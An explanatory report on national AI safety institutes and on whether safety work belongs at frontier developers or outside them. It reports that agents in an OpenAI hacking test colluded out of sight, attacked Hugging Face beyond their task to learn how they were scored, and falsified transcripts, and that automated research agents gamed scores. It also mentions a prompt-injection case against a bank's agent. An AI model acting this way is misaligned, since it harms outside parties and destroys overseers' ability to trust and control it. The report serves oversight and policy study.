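# National and regional AI safety centres and the case for involving more than the frontier developers

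## What national AI safety institutes are and where they came from

A national AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises the state. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and roughly ten other governments have since founded or promised one. Some governments use "security" instead of "safety" in the name, and the United States now calls its body a centre for standards. The European Union gave the job to an office that also enforces its AI law, but few of these bodies can order a company to do anything.

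National AI safety institutes focus on the products of a few frontier developers, companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies also do much of the safety work on their own models. They test models before release, train them to refuse dangerous requests and employ researchers who study why models misbehave. People in the field disagree about how much of this work should move to governments, universities, non-profits and regional centres.

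### What the work consists of

Institutes spend much of their effort testing whether models have dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, describes four methods. Automated tests give the model a large set of tasks and score the results. In red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to draw out harmful behaviour by any means they can find. Uplift studies measure how much the model's help adds to what a person could do alone. Agent evaluations cover systems that act with some autonomy, where the worry is what the system does in pursuit of a goal.

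Testing safeguards is separate from testing what a model knows. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals and filters. The tester assumes that the model has the dangerous knowledge and tries to get past them. How much chemistry a model knows doesn't determine how well it is guarded, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

Both kinds need access to the model. Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before the developer releases it, usually depends on the developer's consent. Open-weight models are easier to study because the developer publishes the parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run and test the model without permission, though only after its release.

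Test results also become outdated. Kore and Dhawan report criticisms from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who point out that small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a result for one version may be a poor guide to the next. The researchers add that a developer can train a model on the test questions. Britain's AI safety institute keeps some of its methods confidential to prevent this, and it does not certify any system as safe.

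Alignment research has the more basic aim of getting models to pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Much of it is ordinary academic science. Among papers accepted at three of the largest machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026, an AI classifier labelled 2,328 as safety research based on their titles and abstracts. Of these, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 457 were about training methods for alignment. Only 55 were about tests for dangerous capabilities, but the conference figures understate this group because much safety work is published in reports and blog posts.

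The remaining kind of work is building resilience, on the assumption that prevention will sometimes fail. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused with or by AI, whatever the developers do. Building it means preparing governments, hospitals, banks and other institutions, and much of that has little to do with how AI models work internally. Germany's new institute, for example, is to assess AI risks and also examine the country's laws for crisis situations, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

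### Who does it now

There is no proper census of the field. The most useful count dates from September 2025 and puts the total at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from about 400 in 2022. Some 600 of them did technical work and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The compiler listed organisations and then estimated their safety staff, largely from their websites and published research, so the figures are rough. Sorting the technical entries by employer gives something like this:

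| Employer | Technical safety staff, 2025 (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Non-profits, training programmes and start-ups | 350 |
| University groups | 130 |
| AI companies that build large models | 90 |
| Government bodies | 50 |

The British institute accounts for nearly all of the government figure. The first row covers very different organisations, including the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, which test models, and the start-up Goodfire, which works on interpretability.

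The company figure is probably much too low. When the large developers declined to say how many safety staff they had, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to estimate the number from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. In her column, published in March 2026 and also run by Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Olson acknowledges errors in both directions. Glass.ai included bug-bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts, but a search of public profiles will also miss people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but gave no figures of their own.

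Counts of safety staff depend heavily on the definition used. The 2025 count found 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, including only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. Glass.ai counted 119 a few months later. Anthropic replied that even this figure "materially understates" the number of people whose daily job is reducing risk, because all its main teams do safety work. Growth may explain some of the gap between the two counts, but most of it probably comes from different definitions of a safety worker.

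Universities have the same problem. The 2025 count covered organisations that identify with AI safety. An academic at one of the listed centres objected that it missed many people who do the research without using the label, as well as many Chinese groups, including some that openly call their work AI safety. The conference data support the point about unlabelled research. Safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. Of the 954 such papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. Most of the recent growth in published safety research has therefore come from people whom a list of safety organisations would miss.

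The developers still contribute heavily to what gets published. Researchers at Google DeepMind helped write 107 of the safety papers at these conferences and led 42 of them, which suggests that company staff often contribute to projects that someone else runs.

Evidence on location is more limited. Of the larger technical employers in the 2025 count, Anthropic, METR and Goodfire are in the San Francisco Bay Area, while Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the British institute are in London. Together these six account for about 200 of the roughly 600 technical staff counted. The count is a fair indication of where dedicated organisations cluster, but it left out so many university researchers and Chinese groups that it is a poor guide to the whole field.

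### From a British taskforce to an international agreement

The institutes' history begins in April 2023, when the British government set up a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, obtained promises from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic that the taskforce could examine their models before release, though no law required the companies to allow this.

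In November 2023 Sunak's government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Japan followed in early 2024.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to support such institutes and link them together. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, published that year by the think tank CFG, compares the bodies of the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore and France. Another five countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea) had also joined the agreement but had announced little about their plans.

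The Seoul statement defined an institute's tasks loosely, as "AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance" (quoted in Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). Because of the "and/or", a government could meet its commitment by publishing guidance without ever testing a model. The members first met as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, and the group has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

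More countries then announced plans. After the Paris summit of February 2025, Kore and Dhawan named India, Canada, Germany, Brazil and Israel as part of a second wave. Such lists mix working institutes with statements of intent. This one included Germany well before its government had formally decided to create an institute. Brazil had announced a body concerned with environmental applications of AI, which is very different work from testing models for weapons knowledge.

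### New names in London and Washington

By the time of the Paris summit, the political mood had changed. The organisers had moved safety to a side event, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. That month the British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI). Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech were now outside its remit, and its website replaced the term "societal impacts" with "societal resilience".

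Critics at the think tank Demos and at the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that a range of harms to people would now go unexamined. They are right that the new remit leaves these harms out, but the change was smaller than the new name suggests. CFG reported in 2024 that the British, American and Japanese institutes and the EU's office were already worried about chemical and biological risks, cybercrime and loss of human control over AI. The British institute kept the part of its agenda that most concerned the frontier developers and dropped much of the rest.

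The American institute also dropped the word "safety" from its name in 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of a new era. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order directs federal agencies to use the new term in official communications. By mid-October NIST was issuing guidance from a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), evidently CAISI renamed to fit the order.

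The centre's independence has become a bigger question than its name, because an institute can be independent of the developers and still depend heavily on the government of the day. The centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to a November Associated Press story carried by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reports that the centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

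### Germany's decision of June 2026

Germany signed up to the Seoul agreement in 2024 and took two years to act on it. On 8 June 2026 its National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided to create a German institute, known as DE-AISI. Wählisch (2026) recounts in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the subject had gained wider attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, against the country's financial system. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, says the new body is modelled on the British institute, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*.

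For now, DE-AISI is a "virtual" institution that borrows capacity from the Federal Office for Information Security for security and from the Federal Network Agency for safety. A ministry spokesperson said in early August that this initial arrangement was already operating, and the formal announcement came on 31 August. Pralle and colleagues describe the institute's planned role as purely non-regulatory, so other authorities will continue to enforce the EU's AI Act. The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity. The government has since said that it will widen the institute's scope in a second phase, but it has not specified how far.

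### Four types of institute

These bodies share a label and an origin in the summits, but they do different jobs. AISI is the clearest case of a testing laboratory inside government. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which set it up to work like a start-up within the state. Its staff examine models themselves, both before and after release, and can report what they find to ministers and developers, but they can't stop a release.

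The American centre, which is part of NIST, also tests frontier models, but as a standards body it can influence companies in a second way, by describing good practice. In October 2026 it published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, together with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. The guidance covers "control incidents", in which AI agents breach their operator's limits by taking significant uninstructed actions. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* highlights the word "uninstructed". If an attacker has tricked the agent with a hidden prompt, the agencies treat its action as instructed, so the event falls outside the definition. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the advice runs from preparation to reporting and includes confirming that an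 agent is contained before it resumes work. Developers are not required to follow the practices, but shared definitions make it easier for companies and governments to compare incidents.

France set up a research centre, the AI Evaluation Center, which brings together Inria, the national institute for computer science research, and LNE, the national laboratory for metrology and testing. Its job is to develop new evaluations, provide the infrastructure to run them and organise a regular testing campaign. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre also began as a research programme, with a government set-up grant in 2022, before AI safety institutes existed.

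The EU AI Office is the only one of the six bodies in CFG's comparison with regulatory powers over developers. It enforces the AI Act, which places legal duties on the providers of advanced models, and the European Commission later gave it the role of safety institute as well. CFG argued in 2024 that it should not count as an institute. A company may be slower to share information with a body that can enforce the law against it, and the office had gone more than three months without appointing a head for its AI safety unit. CFG suggested leaving enforcement to the office and giving the scientific work to a new institution, though a purely scientific institute would lack the office's powers over developers.

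Some governments built their institutes from scratch and others adapted existing bodies. CFG found that new bodies such as the British one generally moved faster, but Singapore is an exception, since it had red-teamed a frontier model by 2024. For Japan, Singapore and France, the table below uses the dates CFG gives for when leaders were appointed, which may differ from the official founding dates.

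| Body | Start | Host or parent body | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | June 2022 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Research centre |
| UK: AISI | April 2023 as a taskforce, November 2023 as an institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Testing laboratory |
| US: CAISI, now CAISSI | Announced November 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Standards body that also tests |
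| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Standards and test methods |
| EU: AI Office | May 2024 | European Commission, digital directorate | Regulator |
| France: AI Evaluation Center | July 2024 | Inria and LNE | Research centre |
| Germany: DE-AISI | Decided June 2026, announced August 2026 | Federal Office for Information Security and Federal Network Agency, for now | Testing and advice, still taking shape |

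## The case for keeping safety work close to the developers

A national institute studies models that others built, usually with whatever access the developer agrees to give. People who want safety work concentrated at the frontier developers argue that the developers have research materials nobody else has, that only a developer can change how it trains a model or cancel a release, and that the field has too few experienced researchers to spread around. A newer argument is that AI systems will soon do much of the research, and the developers run the best ones.

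Much of this case comes from advice on what one more capable person should do with their career. In its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the non-profit careers adviser 80,000 Hours highlights four kinds of job at these companies: technical safety research, some governance work, writing the policies for releasing models safely, and information security. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these are probably among the highest-impact jobs for people who suit them, but its overall answer is "it's complicated". It warns readers off most other jobs at the companies unless they trust the leadership, because those jobs mainly speed up the development of more powerful AI.

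### Access to models and computing

Interpretability researchers need the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. A customer who uses a model over the internet usually sees only the answer, so most of this research is impossible from outside unless the model is open-weight. Training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at earlier stages of its training, let researchers find out roughly when an unwanted behaviour appeared and what the model was learning at the time, which they would otherwise have to guess from the finished model.

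Some experiments also need a lot of computing. To test whether a method can catch a deceptive model, researchers may first train a model to deceive. Others study how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do, which is hard to investigate with a weak model because the problem barely arises. A large budget also pays for more small experiments, so a team can try ten versions of an idea in the time a poorer group needs to try one or two.

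80,000 Hours adds that people inside a company may have better information and stronger collaborators. Those who write its safety policies can talk to the staff who will have to follow them.

The access argument is strongest for questions about the newest closed models, such as what effect a particular training run had or whether a fault appears only in very capable systems. It is weaker for general methods, which researchers can develop on open-weight models. It is also weaker for theoretical research, which needs little computing, and for resilience work, which needs no checkpoints.

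Developers can also give outside researchers access, as they do with AISI, so that outsiders can do at least some of this work. The argument therefore supports moving researchers into the companies only to the extent that the companies won't give outsiders this access.

### The power to change a model or hold it back

A safety finding reduces risk only when somebody acts on it. Suppose a university group finds a better way to stop models deceiving their users. Someone at a developer has to read the paper, believe it, adapt the method to the company's own systems and persuade a manager to pay for it. Any of these steps can fail, and all of them take time, which matters more if very capable systems are only a few years away. When a safety team inside the company does the work, a manager there has the job of making the case for it. One researcher about to join a frontier company's safety team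 gave this shorter route to impact as a reason for joining.

Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, applies the argument to a company that takes little interest in the problem. He imagines a rushed developer where only ten employees are worried about catastrophe from a model that pursues goals of its own. They have little political capital and perhaps 3 per cent of the company's computing, so their safety measures must use few resources and not get in anyone's way. He thinks they could still reduce the risk substantially by gathering evidence of danger, making it harder for a model to escape the company's control and doing alignment research.

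A sceptical commenter with experience at Google replied that almost any useful measure disturbs someone else's work, and that ten typical safety researchers might get closer to 0.3 per cent of the computing. Events at OpenAI give this some support. According to 80,000 Hours, the company had publicly promised 20 per cent of its computing to its "superalignment" team, which reportedly never got it. Several senior members left in spring 2024, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Safety staff may have very little of a developer's authority over its models.

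The leaders of a frontier developer can use their authority in ways that outsiders can't. Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* lists things that frontier developers are unusually well placed to do, including setting good industry practices, showing the public alarming behaviour in their own models and supporting the right regulation. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 policy of tying safety measures to a model's capabilities, which seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within about a year.

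Carlsmith, who was leaving a grant-maker to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, is wary of relying on such actions when they would badly damage the company's business. Commercial rivalry is an obvious reason for doubt. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 said publicly that the company and OpenAI put beating competitors ahead of safety (Fortune, 2026).

The authority argument applies to work that results in a change to the model or its release, such as alignment training, building safeguards and protecting model parameters from theft. It has little bearing on checking a company's claims or making society more resilient.

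Shlegeris's argument also supports placing fewer people inside developers than it may seem to. He says that his reasoning doesn't apply to Anthropic, where one more person adds much less because many employees would already try to implement sensible measures. He also expects most people who worry about these risks to be outside the company in his scenario, and he wants them to produce research that the ten insiders can import. His argument therefore implies having some safety staff at every major developer and a large research community outside.

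### A small pool of experienced researchers

The field had grown so fast that many of the technical staff in the 2025 count must have been fairly new to the work. 80,000 Hours says safety jobs at the developers are very hard to fill because they can require years of experience and a thorough understanding of the technology and its risks.

The argument for concentration is that newcomers can read about research methods alone but mostly learn judgement from someone more experienced, such as which question deserves a month's work, when a surprising result is probably a bug, and when to give up. One experienced researcher can supervise only a few people closely. Several in the same building can share the supervision, criticise one another's drafts and cover gaps in one another's knowledge. If a dozen new institutes hire one each, each of those researchers has to recruit, manage and teach without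 that help. On this view, a new centre can set the field back even when it brings its own money, because it takes its senior staff from teams that were working well.

This is a good argument for large teams, but it doesn't show that developers should employ them. A university or a national institute could also gather twenty experienced people in one place. The developers' main advantage here is pay, which 80,000 Hours says government bodies cannot match. Higher pay helps explain why researchers join developers, but it is a poor reason to think they do the most good there.

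People also disagree about how much one more recruit adds. Far more people want to work on the developers' safety teams than the teams can hire, so someone who turns down an offer might be replaced by someone almost as good. 80,000 Hours gives this argument little weight, noting that the person who got the offer is probably better at the job than the next candidate, and that high salaries and quick hiring suggest the companies are short of talent. Both sides could be right if beginners are plentiful and experienced researchers are scarce.

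Carlsmith sees some benefit in having many colleagues at Anthropic who share his concerns, but he also takes seriously the costs of concentrating safety researchers in one organisation. They may come to think alike or hesitate to criticise their employer, and the field is heavily exposed if that organisation fails. He joined anyway because he thought Anthropic was the best place for him to do this particular job.

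Concentrating safety work at the frontier developers may also narrow the range of topics studied, since most employees at a large company work on an existing research programme. Redwood Research, a non-profit, did much of the early work on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to defeat the safety measures.

Experience gained at a developer can later benefit others. In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours tells staff at frontier companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Yet two of its three examples from OpenAI are people who left. Jade Leung, formerly the company's governance lead, is now chief technology officer of AISI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project.

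The talent argument applies mainly to technical research, where close supervision matters most. How well people can learn that work away from the established teams is an empirical question. The argument applies much less to jobs that draw on other professions. For example, a public-health planner who prepares hospitals for an AI-assisted attack probably would not have joined an interpretability team otherwise.

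### Research done by AI systems

If AI systems can do safety research, progress depends less on the number of human researchers and more on the quality of the systems. A developer has its newest model before anyone else and has the computing power to run many copies of it. It can also apply the copies' findings directly to its next model. Anthropic describes a future in which Claude surpasses the best human alignment researchers and the company might use it to align Claude's stronger successors.

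Some early evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They chose ten faults that public tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small open-weight model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor checked the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score and tried again, repeating the process for up to 48 hours.

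The score measures how much of the distance to perfect performance a method covers on each test:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 40 to 70 out of 100 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven improvement. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on one test and 10 per cent on another, the ordinary average is 50 per cent but the geometric mean is 30 per cent. A method scores zero if at least one test shows no improvement, or if it clearly damages the model's general abilities.

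The agents improved the models on all ten faults, and Anthropic reports that they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, the team paid 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical safety to propose their own methods. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, against 20 per cent for the average human proposal. The best human proposal did far better than average, and Anthropic puts Claude's lead over it at 20 per cent.

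Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not see a result and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. The scoring probably made the lack of revision a bigger handicap, because an idea scores zero if any one test shows no improvement. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero. A researcher who could see which test had failed might have fixed the problem the next day. The study shows that agents can search through many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour each against $150 for a human researcher, but it doesn't show that they have better ideas.

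Most of the study could also have been done outside a frontier developer. The models being repaired were small and public, and outsiders can pay to use Opus 4.8. At $4 an hour each, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, plus the cost of graphics processors and the other models that check and score their work. Anthropic has published the software for running the agents, so a university group could do similar research. The agents also relied heavily on published work. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods built on a single known technique.

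In one experiment that did need a developer, the team gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found about 2,400 training examples that closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Because no outsider had that checkpoint, this is the study's best support for the automation argument, but the evidence is narrow. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise its score on an audit of the ten chosen faults, whereas Anthropic's own training has to prepare a model for everything its users might ask.

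How far automation favours the developers will depend mostly on the gap between the models they use internally and the ones they sell. If outsiders can rent models almost as good as the internal ones, automation may help small institutes more than large companies, because the institutes are the ones short of staff. But more of the research will move to the developers if they keep their best systems to themselves for long periods.

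Automation also depends on having a reliable way to recognise success. The later wording of the study, "well-characterized", is more accurate than the broader title of its blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Even though agents had clear scores to aim for, the team caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Where no good test exists, supervisors could miss a mistaken or dishonest result. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests and refine the methods that agents find. People outside the developers can do much of that work, as well as the policy and resilience work that no benchmark measures.

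## The case for safety capacity outside the developers

Even a developer with the best-equipped safety researchers may be the wrong body to judge its own models, because it has a conflict of interest. Advocates of safety capacity outside the developers also argue that governments hold secret knowledge that companies lack, that ministers can't respond to risks they don't understand, and that many failures appear only once a bank or hospital starts using a model. These arguments support different kinds of institution. An independent examiner would address the conflict of interest, whereas a hospital that relies on a diagnostic tool needs competent staff of its own.

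### Developers as judges of their own models

Anyone testing a model for dangerous capabilities has to decide how many attempts to give it, how much help to provide and what score counts as worrying. A developer's staff make these decisions while colleagues wait to release the product. A slightly lenient choice at each step is enough to produce a reassuring result, even if nobody is dishonest. OpenAI partly accepts this point, saying that outside assessors provide "additional protections against self-confirmation".

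Commercial pressure also affects how a company responds to a worrying result. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing an accident that would cost its developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. The expected loss is $50 million for the developer and $500 million for society, including the developer. If removing the risk means a delay that costs the developer $100 million, the delay is worthwhile for society but not for the company. The same problem arises whenever other people would bear most of the harm. Lawsuits can make developers bear more of it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the state's attorney general alleges that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". But courts usually act after the damage is done, and a company may be unable to pay for a very large disaster.

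Developers can also revise their own promises. In its 2023 safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Defenders of the change say Anthropic now promises to publish more about the risks, describe the measures the whole industry would need and seek outside reviewers. A pause by one company may also achieve little if its rivals carry on. The new policy may well be more realistic, but Anthropic alone decided that the old promise no longer applied, and the people who had relied on it had no say. Anthropic itself argued in 2025 that governments need to enforce transparency about developers' safety plans.

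### Secret knowledge and public decisions

Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires recognising correct answers, many of which governments keep secret. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that some national-security evaluations may be open only to state bodies authorised to handle sensitive information. Intelligence agencies may also know which groups are seeking such weapons and what is holding them back. A model's help with an obscure laboratory step matters much more if that step has already stopped a real group.

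Only some governments have much to contribute here, because a state without a weapons programme or a large intelligence service has less classified knowledge to test models against. Even a well-informed government needs access to the model, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with those two institutes as voluntary. Organisations outside government can also do some weapons-related work. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. When the decisive evidence is classified, the public has to trust a government's summary instead of a company's.

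Governments without such secrets still have to make decisions about AI. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had proved models to be "tools of global and national strategic consequence". A finance ministry that hears about a model like this has to decide quickly whether to warn the banks, and the people who know the model best work for the company selling it. Officials who have tested earlier models can at least ask what the new one did, under what conditions and with how much human help. The British institute's original mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

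Officials also need technical knowledge to write and enforce rules. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces a 2024 statement in which Chinese and Western scientists suggested that states could require independent experts to approve a developer's "safety case" before it further trains or deploys its most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause harm. Officials who can't follow that argument can only check that the developer has submitted it.

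For many decisions, a government may need only a small team that can read other people's test results critically, rather than a laboratory as large as a developer's. But even a small team needs people whom developers also want to hire, and the British institute opened a San Francisco office to be near such people. The team's knowledge also has to reach the ministers and agencies that make the decisions, and they have to be willing to act on it.

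### Failures that appear in use

A developer can measure how often a model misreads a medical record, but it can't know how carefully the staff of a particular hospital will check the model's answers. Security raises similar problems. Suppose a bank connects an AI agent to its email, and an attacker sends a message with hidden instructions to transfer money. The developer's training affects how often the agent obeys such instructions, but the bank decides whether the agent can make transfers and whether a person has to approve them.

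The EU's AI Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it, from its deployer, which uses it. Once the Act's rules for high-risk uses apply, a bank that scores loan applicants with AI will need competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs, even if the bank had no part in training the model.

Older industries divide safety work in a similar way. An aircraft manufacturer must show that a design is safe before it enters service, but international rules also require airlines, maintenance organisations and air traffic services to manage safety. Their staff deal with worn parts, bad weather and tired crews, which the manufacturer can't fully reproduce in tests.

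With medicines, part of the reason is statistical. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, the chance that a trial of 3,000 people contains no case at all is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.74

So about three in four such trials would miss it. Trials may also exclude people who are pregnant or taking several other drugs. Regulators therefore collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, hospitals and manufacturers after approving a drug.

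Bank supervision may be the closest comparison because it also concerns models. Banks use statistical models to estimate credit losses and value assets, and a bad model can cost them a lot of money. In 2011 two American regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance telling banks to manage the risks of the models they used, including those they bought. The regulators wanted "effective challenge", in which informed people without a stake in a model question its assumptions and limits. They also expected a bank that relied heavily on a model to examine it more thoroughly than one that used it for minor decisions.

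These comparisons make a good case for competence wherever people use AI for something important, but they don't show that deployers need the same specialists as a frontier developer. A hospital rarely needs an interpretability researcher, but it does need clinicians, security engineers and purchasing staff who understand how AI systems fail. A lawyer alone can't work out whether an agent has too many permissions, for example, and the technical staff needed for that may be harder to find. In a 2025 survey by the privacy association IAPP and the company Credo AI, about half of the AI-governance professionals worked in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance roles. The true share may be lower, because a privacy association is likely to reach many lawyers.

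### Harm before there is an operator

The comparison with other industries fails for harm that occurs before deployment. An aircraft under construction stays in the factory, and a drug has no effect until somebody takes it, but an AI agent can act on the outside world while its developer is still training or testing it.

OpenAI had an incident of this kind in July 2026 while running a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof, but faults in the test made some of the tasks impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages. Hundreds of agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for clues about how the test scored their work.

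No customer was using these agents, so better customer oversight could not have prevented the attack. Competence outside the developer still mattered, because the victim, Hugging Face, had to defend itself. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its later technical report.

Training and internal use therefore need some oversight inside the developer. Bank regulators also set a precedent for this by placing examiners inside large banks to spot risks that could hurt the public. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has used this comparison to explain why it admits outside evaluators, while conceding that the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't choose its supervisor.

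### What outside investigators found at OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

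The investigators' most useful contribution was to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They concluded that the agents did it mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Locking the answers away more securely would therefore have left the main motive in place. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

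The investigators also found that agents had tried to falsify the evidence. Some had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such falsifications, all on a small scale. Anyone investigating a similar incident now has reason to check the transcripts before relying on them.

Having outsiders there also improved the data. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but after the investigators asked how it had put the datasets together and pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and gave them a more complete set of transcripts. It is harder to say how much they added to OpenAI's own account, because the company drew partly on their work when it wrote its report. The investigators did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

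OpenAI also controlled much of the inquiry. It excluded from the scope earlier incidents during training, a later breach of its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its planned remedies. A month before, METR had proposed that a thorough outside investigation should look for the training runs that had reinforced the bad behaviour and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that such an investigation could take weeks or months. The August investigation explained much of what the agents did but left most of METR's questions open.

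OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They say they marked every redaction important to their conclusions. A more basic weakness is that they had far too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

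METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for its experiments. It also acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

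### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

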